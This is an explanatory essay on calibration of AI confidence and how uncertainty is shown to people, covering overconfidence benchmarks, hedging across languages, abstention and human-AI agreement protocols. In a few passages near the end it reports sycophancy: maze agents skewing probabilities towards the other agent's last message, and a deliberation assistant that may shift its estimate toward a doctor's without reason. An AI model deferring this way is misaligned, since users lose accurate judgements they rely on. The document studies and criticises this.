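Some leading models do well on short questions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of these were about facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. These are some of the Brier scores, where lower is better:

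| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard setting | 0.117 |
| Random guesses at 25% confidence | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. The comparison with people means little because it is based on one volunteer who had a minute per question.

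A newer model did worse when it had to find its answers in evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports 123 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test where the relevant evidence was hard to find. The model gave 118 of them a confidence of 90% or more, averaging 98.4%, but only 81.4% of those 118 were right. By our count, they included 22 of its 26 wrong answers, so a person who checked only answers below 90% would have missed most of the errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence ratings more widely.

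The way people ask a model how sure it is also matters. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), more detailed instructions for rating confidence improved calibration in every GPT, Claude and Gemini model tested. The newer models' verdicts also matched their stated confidence more closely. But the models were judging other text, which may be easier to rate than their own work.

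The largest errors appear on unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed those that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% of settling each one, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying "50%" every time.

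The estimates were still somewhat informative. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the ratings to choose which problems to try first, although nine successes are too few to show how reliable the ranking is.

The design probably exaggerates the model's usual overconfidence. The model selected its own problems, and any random error in its estimates would make it more likely to select ones it had overrated. A well-calibrated model would not show this effect, but the 51-point gap may not apply to problems that someone else picks. Developers have also released newer models since these tests.

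People can correct some of a model's overconfidence if they keep records of how often it is right. If answers given with "98%" confidence were right 82% of the time in similar cases, a doctor should treat "98%" as 82%. But if the model gives "98%" for almost every answer, she still can't tell which answers to check.

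## How should a model's uncertainty be shown to people?

If a doctor knows that a model is right only 82% of the time when it reports 98% confidence, she can correct for the difference. Most chatbot answers don't include a confidence figure, so people judge them by how fluent, detailed and confident they sound. Training a model to be well calibrated therefore helps only if people are shown its confidence in a form they can use.

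### The reader's confidence and the model's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares the probabilities that language models assigned to their answers with people's estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The 301 participants saw the questions and the models' explanations, but not the probabilities. Few of them knew enough to check the exam answers, so they had to rely on the explanations.

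In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, the 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. The researchers call the difference between the model's confidence and the reader's the calibration gap, and give an example in which the model's confidence in an answer is 46% and the reader's is 95%. They also describe a discrimination gap, which arises when the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than readers' confidence does.

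Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It has 90% confidence in 50 of them, and 45 of those are right. It has 30% confidence in the other 50, and 15 of those are right. All 100 read equally well, so a reader gives each an 80% chance of being right. Only 60 are right, so she is 20 points too confident on average, and she can't tell which half is more reliable. The general warnings under many chat windows might make her more cautious, but they wouldn't help her choose which answers to check.

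The other 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When an explanation opened with a phrase that matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed.

The calibration gap may be a different size on everyday questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated these answers. This objection applies less to the effect of length, which doesn't depend on how hard the questions were.

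### Percentages, hedges, marks and sets

Suppose a model gives the breathless patient a 78% chance of pneumonia, 15% of a clot, 5% of asthma and 2% of something else. An interface could present this in several ways:

| Format | What the doctor might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Pneumonia, 78%" | It doesn't show which part of a long answer is doubtful |
| Hedging words | "This is probably pneumonia" | People read "probably" differently |
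| Marked passages | A report with the doubtful parts highlighted | The unmarked parts may look safe |
| Set of possible answers | "Pneumonia or a clot" | A long set gives little guidance |

The software builds the set by adding diagnoses, most probable first, until their probabilities total at least 90%. Here, pneumonia and a clot total 93%. The doctor still sees the clot, and the set grows when the model is less certain, so she can see the uncertainty without interpreting a number. But she can no longer see that the model gives pneumonia five times the probability of a clot.

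Percentages and sets both pass on any errors in the model's probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A raw percentage could therefore mislead people most on hard questions, where they most need help.

Hedging words sound more natural, but models don't use them reliably unless someone asks them to. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, converted hedges into numbers and compared them with accuracy on three sets of factual questions. These are the calibration errors for GPT-5 mini:

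| How the model expressed confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual wording | 48.4 points | 25.4 points | 29.2 points |
| Hedges, when told to hedge if unsure | 34.2 points | 21.1 points | 23.1 points |
| A percentage | 28.9 points | 32.2 points | 32.7 points |

Once the model had instructions to hedge, its hedges were better calibrated than its percentages on two of the three sets. But on those two sets, the percentages separated right answers from wrong ones better. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random from PopQA, the right one has the higher percentage 79% of the time and the more confident wording 67% of the time. Someone deciding which answers to check would do better with the percentages.

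Converting words to numbers also hides a lot of disagreement between readers. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of how confident different phrases sounded. They kept only the 12,762 that were close to the average rating from workers who had followed the instructions carefully. Many of the discarded ratings were probably careless, but some may have come from people who read the phrases differently. A hedge calibrated for the average careful reader can still mislead others.

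### The same hedge in another language

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) compared how GPT-4o and two Llama models express certainty in five languages. The models answered exam questions and included a phrase saying how certain they were. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, like "I think", compared with about 4% in English. In Mandarin, 80% of its phrases were strong.

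The researchers then recruited bilingual people, 45 for each language they compared with English. Each person saw hard geography questions with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. These are the results for strongly worded answers:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer was wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
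| People relied on the answer | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Both, if independent | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

People relied more on every kind of confidence phrase in Japanese than in English, including the weak ones, even though hedging was more common in Japanese. This would make sense if "I think" is partly a matter of politeness in Japanese, because it would then be a weaker sign of doubt. Developers who have tested hedges in English therefore can't assume that translations will have the same effect.

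The last row is a rough estimate because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. It also covers only strongly worded answers, which are less common in Japanese, so it doesn't show that Japanese speakers face the greatest overall risk. Rathi and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer confident mistakes, though how people read the phrases is less likely to have changed.

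People tend to rely on an answer that shows neither confidence nor doubt even more than on one that sounds certain, so leaving out hedges doesn't solve the problem of overreliance.

### Marking words, arguments or whole answers

A long answer can be right about the disease and wrong about the dose, and a single percentage or hedge for the whole answer doesn't show which part is uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed displays help. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a small version of GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before they decided.

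Each person saw one of four versions. The first gave no information about uncertainty, and the second had a bar with one rating for the whole answer. The third was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each. The last shaded individual words, with a darker red for words to which the model had given a lower probability. Bold figures differ significantly from the first column:

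| | No uncertainty | Overall rating | Marked arguments | Marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | **73.0%** |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | no significant drop | **31.8%** | no significant drop |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant drop | **24.7%** | no significant drop |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | **4.09** | **3.96** | 4.16 |
| Correct answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

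None of the displays made people more accurate or better at detecting errors. Participants rejected 48.3% of the AI's wrong answers without any display, 44.9% with an overall rating, 48.1% with marked arguments and 42.7% with marked words. These differences could be due to chance, but no display raised the rate.

Shading words in red to show the model's uncertainty raised people's agreement with right answers from 82.7% to 88.6% and with wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%. The shading should have made people more wary of wrong answers, but it may have given them a false impression of safety. Token probabilities also reflect the wording, so a fluent sentence can be false and still have almost no red.

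The marked arguments had a more mixed effect. With them, participants searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers, about the same as the average without a display, but for only 16% of the right ones, so many of the searches they skipped were unnecessary. However, the percentages in the diagram came from the model itself, so people who trusted the diagram instead of looking elsewhere had little protection when the model was confidently wrong.

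The overall rating and the marked arguments also made people less sure of their own answers. This could be an improvement, since about a third of those answers were wrong, but a five-point scale can't show whether the lower confidence was better calibrated. No display significantly changed participants' confidence in the AI.

The experiment fairly tests three displays that a company might build today, but it can't isolate the effect of detail because the displays also differed in how they measured uncertainty and how they looked. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because current estimates often show high confidence in wrong answers. The same displays might be more useful with a better-calibrated model.

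### Probabilities or explanations?

The best format may also depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared probabilities with explanations on two kinds of problem. In one experiment, 100 students found the missing panel in abstract visual puzzles. In another, 80 students answered verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right 60% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's probability for every option, which includes the information in a set of possible answers. Others saw a written explanation from a language model:

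| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal logic | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal logic | Explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal logic | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

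On verbal logic, the explanations clearly worked best. They helped people accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones, and the group that saw them was the only one in either experiment to do significantly better than the AI's 60% accuracy. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%.

The advantage of probabilities on the visual puzzles is much less certain. Each group had only 20 people, and neither accuracy nor error correction differed significantly between the kinds of support. People shown probabilities also did no better than they would have by accepting every AI answer.

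Readers can check a verbal argument step by step more easily than they can check a verbal account of a visual pattern. This fits the earlier evidence that explanations help when they make mistakes easier to spot. But the experiments also used different models. The probabilities for the visual puzzles came from a specialised image model and were often spread across several options. On verbal logic, ChatGPT-5 frequently gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so showing those probabilities could do little to warn people of errors. Better probabilities might have changed the result.

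People may also underuse good probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate answers to a visual puzzle would have been if software had used the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, nine points higher than the same participants achieved when they saw the probabilities. The researchers devised this rule after the experiment, so the figure may be too high. Still, it suggests that software should sometimes use the model's confidence to decide which cases need a person, as well as displaying it.

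### Confidence spreads from the AI to the person

Showing people an AI's confidence can also change how sure they are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted other people's incomes. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, then another 40 alone, and rated their own confidence throughout. Their confidence moved towards the AI's when they worked with it, and stayed closer to the AI's when they worked alone again.

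Confidence changed less among participants who learned immediately whether each decision was correct. This is reassuring for jobs with quick feedback, but a doctor who finds out weeks later whether a diagnosis was right, or never does, has less to keep her confidence steady.

This drift would undermine the common proposal to let whoever is more confident decide each case. Suppose a doctor is right 65% of the time and knows it, while a model is right 80% of the time and gives its confidence as 80%. The rule correctly lets the model decide. But if working with the model raises the doctor's confidence to 85% without making her more accurate, the rule will let her decide instead.

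### When understating confidence teaches people more

The drift could also be useful if people start out too confident. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction after each of their own judgements. In the final test, they judged cells without feedback or the AI.

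The AI was right about 94% of the time, and everyone knew this. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another group saw probabilities that the researchers had adjusted to match its accuracy. More than 80% of these adjusted probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

The researchers measured calibration error as the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often cells were blasts. Taking the square root gives a typical gap in percentage points:

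| What people saw | Typical error of the AI's probabilities | People's error before | People's error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understated probabilities | 19 points | 25 points | 20 points |
| Accurate probabilities | 7 points | 25 points | little change |
| Verdict only | | 26 points | little change |

Only the understated display improved people's calibration. At the start, when people in this group said a cell was 90% likely to be a blast, about 65% of such cells were blasts, according to a fitted curve and ignoring a small general bias. By the end, the figure was about 77%, so they were still overconfident, but less than before.

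The people who had seen probabilities mostly learned to be less certain about everything, rather than learning which cells were difficult. All three groups improved at classifying cells by three or four percentage points, with no clear difference between them. After correcting everyone's answers for their general level of overconfidence, the researchers found no sign that people who had seen probabilities were better at deciding which cells called for more doubt.

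Reporting a model's confidence honestly can conflict with teaching people to judge their own. A model that is right 94% of the time should usually be very confident, but copying that confidence will make a novice who is right 70% of the time worse calibrated. The paper cites Li and colleagues' finding that this happened to people who were already overconfident.

But the conflict probably depends on how much the person and the model differ in ability. If novices simply copy a general level of confidence, a calibrated AI that was right 70% of the time should teach them just as well without understating its confidence. Understated confidence would also probably harm people who are already too cautious. The experiment covered one visual task, one model and a single session of about an hour, so we don't know whether the improvement lasts or extends to experts. The result is a good reason to match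 practice material to the learner, but it doesn't show that understated confidence is generally better.

Understating a model's confidence would be especially risky when someone has to make a real decision. Suppose a doctor choosing between two diagnoses, a clot and pneumonia, considers them equally likely until she examines the patient and becomes 75% sure of a clot. A model with independent evidence assigns 94% confidence to pneumonia. By Bayes' rule, she should now give pneumonia an 84% chance. If the screen showed the model's confidence as only 70%, the same calculation would give 44%, and she would wrongly stay with the clot. The paper itself cites Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who found that people made more accurate decisions with an AI's help when its stated confidence was more extreme.

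The researchers oppose secretly misreporting a model's confidence. They argue that the accurate figure should remain available and that any altered version should be openly labelled and limited to a stated purpose. A hospital could, for example, show cautious probabilities in a training exercise and accurate ones on the ward. Labelling the cautious probabilities might not make the training less effective, since participants already knew that the AI was 94% accurate when they saw them. But nobody told participants that the display understated the AI's confidence, so this still needs testing.

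### When the model gives no advice

A system can also show uncertainty by abstaining, or withholding its advice on some cases. Suppose a model makes 80 diagnoses with 95% confidence and 20 with 40% confidence, and is well calibrated. If it always gives advice, 84 of the 100 diagnoses are right. If it withholds the 20 doubtful ones, 95% of its remaining advice is right, and the doctor knows which patients need more of her attention. But she loses eight correct diagnoses and any useful information the model could have given about the other 12 patients.

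Abstention might also change how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people and eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were sound. The experiment used the judge-advisor design, and participants never learned whether they had chosen well.

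Everyone received advice on the first two tasks. In one group, the AI then displayed "No advice available" on two of the next four, chosen at random. In the other group, it advised on every task, and on two of those four it recommended the second sound option whatever the participant had picked. On the last two tasks, the AI in both groups always recommended a sound option that differed from the participant's choice. This is how often people switched to it:

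| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% or so who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two rows in how people responded to abstention was statistically significant, but the drop among everyone else was not. Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from tiring of the AI's advice, but they did not become keener on it than they had been at the start. Among experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% when the AI always advised and went from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained.

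Wolczynski and colleagues think it did this by sparing experts the effort of weighing so many recommendations. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained reported less mental effort, 2.1 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale, while other participants reported no difference. But reduced mental effort accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase, so most of it remains unexplained. Experts in the comparison group may also have lost patience with an AI that recommended swapping one sound option for another. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, though with only 115 self-rated experts they could have missed a moderate effect.

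Accepting more advice was useful because the AI's advice was always sound. Compared with experts whose AI always advised, experts with the abstaining AI were more likely to end up with a good option relative to other participants. If some of the advice had been wrong, greater acceptance could also have increased overreliance, which this experiment could not detect.

The abstentions also revealed nothing about the AI's uncertainty, because the software withheld advice at random. Participants, however, had read that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to be beneficial. Withholding advice at random let the researchers study the experience of an AI that sometimes abstains separately from any improvement in its advice. If a real product did the same, the explanation would be false, and people would be wrong to treat the remaining advice as more reliable. Abstention discloses uncertainty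 only if the system withholds advice when it is more likely to be wrong.

Removing a model's low-confidence diagnoses may deprive novices of help they want, so a hospital could hide those diagnoses behind a button instead. An experienced doctor could ignore the button, and a trainee could press it to see "pneumonia, 40%" and the model's other likely diagnoses.

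## Can a conversation be designed to bring both sides closer to the truth?

A trainee who presses a button to see "pneumonia, 40%" gets information from the model but gives it none. A conversation can pass information both ways, but it can also let an agreeable model and a trusting user reinforce each other's mistakes. The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this risk by keeping their judgements separate. Computer scientists have looked for rules under which conversation makes both sides more accurate.

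### Agreement without shared evidence

The game theorist Robert Aumann published his agreement theorem in 1976. It concerns two people who start with the same beliefs (a shared prior), see different evidence and apply Bayes' rule perfectly. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal.

Exchanging numbers can bring them to this point. Say the doctor and the model both start from a 50% chance of a clot, and their evidence is independent given the true diagnosis. Her examination alone takes her to 60%, which is odds of 1.5. The X-ray and blood results alone take the model to 20%, or odds of 0.25. They then talk:

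1. The model reports 20%.
2. The doctor applies Bayes' rule, as she did to the model's diagnosis of pneumonia, and reports 27% (odds of 0.375).
3. The model divides 0.375 by its own odds of 0.25, which shows that her examination multiplied the odds by 1.5. It moves to 27% too.

They would have reached the same answer by pooling all their evidence, yet the doctor never mentioned the swollen calf.

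This works only because the doctor and the model started with the same prior. If the model had started from 20%, because a fifth of the patients in its training data had clots, its report of 20% would mean that the X-ray and blood results had not changed its estimate. The doctor should then stay at 60%. Real doctors and models learn from different patients, so they have no reason to share a prior, and neither can do exact Bayesian calculations about something as complicated as a patient. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that perfect reasoners can get close to agreement in a limited number of messages. But Collina, Goel and colleagues point out in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) that the number of steps his method needs to compute those messages grows faster than exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks.

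### The agreement protocol

Collina and colleagues replace perfect reasoning with a weaker requirement, which anyone can check against records of past cases. Their protocol has five steps:

1. The model and the person each receive their own information about a case.
2. The model makes a prediction, such as a 70% chance of a clot.
3. The person replies with a prediction of her own.
4. They take turns revising until two predictions in a row are within a set tolerance, such as 10 percentage points.
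5. Both learn the true outcome and go on to the next case.

In another version, they exchange actions instead of numbers. Each names the option, such as a scan or antibiotics, that is best according to its own prediction. They stop when each rates the other's choice as nearly as good as its own.

The requirement is conversation calibration. A person's predictions must be right on average, given both her current prediction and the model's last one, and the same goes for the model. As a formula:

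E[y | pₖ = v, pₖ₋₁ = v′] = v

Here y is 1 if the patient has a clot and 0 if not, pₖ is the prediction in round k, and E is the average over all the cases that reach that round. The equation must hold for every pair of values v and v′.

This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Imagine a doctor who replies "30%" about 100 patients:

| Model's last prediction | Doctor's reply | Patients | Patients with a clot | Observed rate |
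|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 70% | 30% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Thirty of the 100 patients had a clot, so her prediction of 30% is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. It isn't conversation-calibrated, because she ignored the model's prediction and could have been more accurate by answering 10% for the first group and 50% for the second.

A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior meets the requirement automatically. But meeting it is much easier than reasoning perfectly, because the requirement depends on only the last two predictions, not the whole conversation. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets it, whoever is on the other side.

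### Why the conversation has to end

Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance of a clot for each of 100 patients, and the doctor replies "40%". If she is conversation-calibrated, 40 of them have a clot. The Brier score is then 0.33 for the model's prediction and 0.24 for hers. The improvement of 0.09 is exactly the square of the 0.3 gap between them. This relationship holds for any pair of predictions, and also when the model revises the doctor's.

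So whenever a reply differs from the last prediction by more than the tolerance, ε, the average squared error in those cases falls by more than ε². If a share δ of all cases is still unresolved, the average over all cases falls by at least ε²δ in each round. Squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

When they exchange actions, the measure of progress is how well the chosen action turns out, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round of disagreement improves this by ε instead of ε². With a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure share of 0.1, these are the limits for reaching agreement in at least 90% of cases:

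| What they exchange | Limit on rounds | With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
| Actions | 1/(εδ) | 100 |

The two rows aren't quite comparable, because 0.1 means ten percentage points in the first and a tenth of the outcome scale in the second. The limits also assume near-perfect conversation calibration. With some allowance for error, they become 2,000 and 101.

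Limits such as 1,000 messages are worst cases, and nobody would exchange that many about one patient. A conversation would need that many only if the model started out completely certain and always wrong, and every disagreement was barely larger than the tolerance. By the same reasoning, a model that starts with a Brier score of 0.138 needs at most 138 rounds, and larger disagreements would end the conversation sooner.

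### What agreement can leave out

Conversation calibration does not rule out cognitive surrender. A doctor who repeated a calibrated model's prediction every time would satisfy it, even though she and the model would agree immediately and her examination would contribute nothing. The protocol guarantees only that the final predictions are, on average, at least as accurate as each side's first one. Because the doctor makes her first prediction after seeing the model's, she can meet that guarantee by copying it.

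Two parties can also use their evidence properly and still fail to combine it. In a medical version of an example from the sequel, *Collaborative Prediction* by Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), a drug is dangerous for patients who carry exactly one of two gene variants. Half of all patients carry each variant, independently of the other. The doctor has a patient's result for one variant and the model has the result for the other. Either result alone leaves the chance of danger at 50%, so both predict 50% and the conversation ends. Sharing the results would have shown whether the drug was dangerous for that patient.

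The sequel sets a stricter standard for both sides. For every combination of the last two predictions, each side must do at least as well as the best simple rule that uses that side's evidence. The doctor who repeats the model's prediction would now fail, because a rule that took account of the swollen calf would predict more accurately.

If both sides pass, their final predictions are about as accurate as the best rule in a chosen set of rules that use all the evidence, provided one condition holds. Whenever a rule based on the pooled evidence would beat guessing the average, some rule based on one side's evidence must also do so, at least slightly. The gene example breaks this condition because neither result is useful alone. Rules that add up points, such as two for a swollen calf and minus three for a cloudy patch on the X-ray, satisfy it. When findings matter mainly in combination, a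 doctor and a model should share the findings themselves, not just their predictions.

### Would it work with people?

Collina and colleagues' method can correct the model's predictions, but the doctor would have to correct her own. People tend to adopt an AI's confidence as well as its answers, so we shouldn't assume they would correct their own predictions without training.

They would also need many cases with known outcomes. The number that guarantees enough calibration grows in proportion to 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion when both values are 0.1, ignoring a constant factor. A doctor who saw 5,000 patients a year would need 200,000 years to see that many. Doubling both values to 0.2 reduces the number to about two million. This is another worst case, because the guarantee has to hold even if someone deliberately picks the most difficult sequence of patients. But doctors often don't learn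 the outcomes, and without them neither side can correct its errors.

### Two agents, one maze

The action version should reach agreement in fewer rounds, but naming an action can hide how close the decision was. Suppose a drug is right for everyone except patients who have both condition A and condition B. The model has data on A, and the doctor knows about B. 22% of patients have both conditions, 26% have only A, 26% have only B and 26% have neither.

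If the model's condition is absent, the drug is certainly right. If it is present, the drug is right for 26 out of every 48 patients, or 54%. The model recommends the drug in both cases, so the doctor learns nothing from it. Her own calculation also favors the drug, so she gives it to the 22% of patients who shouldn't have it. If the model had instead reported the probability that the drug was right, 54% or 100%, she could have identified all of them.

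Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an abstract version of this example and then test the idea on AI agents. Two agents had to find their way through a maze on a grid of six by six squares. Each agent saw a different half of the squares. They exchanged messages for four rounds before each move, the last one to speak chose the move, and a single wrong move ended the attempt. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4-mini, attempted 30 mazes ten times each. The researchers varied what the agents could send:

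| Message | Result |
|---|---|
| The preferred move | The baseline |
| A stated probability for each move | Slightly better than the baseline for one model, similar or worse for three |
| The same probabilities, corrected | At least twice the success rate of uncorrected probabilities, for all four models |
| The share of ten sampled answers that chose each move | Better than stated probabilities for one of two models tested |
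| The full response | Almost no success, for both models tested |

A small program made the corrections. It had learned from 100 other mazes how often each move was right, given an agent's stated probabilities and the other agent's last message. This method approximates conversation calibration and needed far fewer cases than the theoretical guarantee requires.

Part of the improvement had little to do with communication. The route ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude fix that replaced any prediction favouring "up" or "left" with equal chances of "down" and "right". For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as the correction program. For GPT-5, the program did slightly better after several rounds, which is modest evidence that the agents used the finer probabilities.

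Surprisingly, full responses failed even though they contained the most information. The puzzle itself wasn't too hard for GPT-5.4-nano, which solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. Long messages may have made the useful facts hard to find. The instructions also told the agents to hurry, which probably made it harder for them to follow each other's reasoning.

Shi and colleagues also studied sycophancy in small models they had trained on mazes. These models improved from round to round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. When the researchers distorted the probabilities to make them overconfident and pull them towards the other agent's last message, success fell with each round. Correcting each message on its own undid part of the damage from overconfidence. When both distortions were present, a correction that also used the previous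 message undid nearly all the damage.

An example with invented numbers shows why the previous message matters. Suppose an agent believes a move has a 40% chance of being right, but adds half the difference between the other agent's last report and 50%. If the other agent reported 80%, the first agent adds 15 points and reports 55%. Anyone who knows about this habit and saw the 80% can subtract the 15 points to recover the 40%. But if the agent ignored its own evidence and only repeated the other's report, nobody could recover that evidence from what it said.

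The experiment involved no people, and few real decisions are limited to four possible moves. Still, it suggests that asking a model for probabilities isn't enough, and that someone needs to correct those probabilities using records of past conversations.

### Discussing the reasons

Most people would rather exchange reasons than repeatedly revise a number. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) designed a discussion that keeps some of this structure. The person divides the decision into factors and states how much each one matters and why. The AI does the same, they discuss the factors they disagree on, and either can revise its view. A specialised model supplies the predictions, and a language model handles the conversation.

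For the breathless patient, the comparison might look like this:

| Factor | Doctor's view | Model's view |
|---|---|---|
| Swollen calf | Raises the chance of a clot by 30 points | No data |
| Cloudy patch on the X-ray | Hasn't looked | Lowers it by 35 points |
| Breathlessness | Raises it by 5 points | Raises it by 5 points |

This shows each side what the other is missing, which neither "clot" nor "60%" could do. The doctor now knows she should look at the X-ray and that the model's estimate doesn't account for the calf.

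Ma and colleagues tested their system on graduate admissions. People who had been admitted to a graduate programme predicted whether applicants would get an offer. Those who deliberated with the AI were more accurate and relied on it more appropriately than those who used a conventional assistant that explained its recommendations.

The researchers call the study exploratory. They deliberately chose cases that people and the AI got right only about 50% to 55% of the time. When the AI is no better than the person, there is a lot to gain from working out who is right about what, but the researchers accept that deliberation may be unnecessary when one side is already very good at the task. The experiment also compared the deliberation system as a whole with the conventional assistant, so the benefit could have come from writing down opinions about each factor rather than from the discussion.

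The AI in this system can also compromise, which is risky. If the doctor insists that the patient has a clot but gives no reason, and the model moves its estimate toward hers, the model is being sycophantic, even though the exchange looks like deliberation. A new estimate should be accompanied by the fact that changed it.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) proposes a gentler approach, in which the AI extends the person's own reasoning instead of presenting a rival view. People may find this easier to work with, but an assistant that builds on a wrong guess could leave that guess untested, as the chatbot did in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle.

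### When the AI asks the questions

Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer. This should improve the answer, since the user may have left out something important. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how these questions affect the user.

In one study, 180 participants each considered three everyday decisions, such as planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference the participant could choose. For half of the participants, the AI assistant asked about two of the preferences and then followed them. The other half received an answer straight away. Each person saw one sound answer and two that broke a requirement. For example, one answer recommended a lock that the participant could install herself, as she wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when she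 needed it installed within one.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers in which people named the error | 38% | 30% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the last. People who answered questions also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't report significantly more trust in the assistant.

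The questions made people more likely to accept both sound and faulty answers, by similar amounts, without making them noticeably worse at telling the two apart. Some of this increase was reasonable because the answers now matched people's preferences. If the same increases applied to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, then out of every 100 answers, people would accept about 13 more sound ones and one more faulty one. That would often be worthwhile, but not if the faulty answer could kill someone.

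The more worrying result is that people were less likely to catch an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked them about. They accepted 60% of the faulty answers unchanged when the error was in such a part, compared with 43% when it was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, and they named the error 23% of the time, compared with 37%. People may have felt that a topic was settled once they had discussed it, or they may have looked less closely at text that reflected their own choice. Zheng and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because the assistant always used the answers it received.

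These errors were also relatively easy to find, since people only had to compare the answer with a list of requirements. In a pilot study with 21 people, six spotted an error of this kind and only one spotted a factual error.

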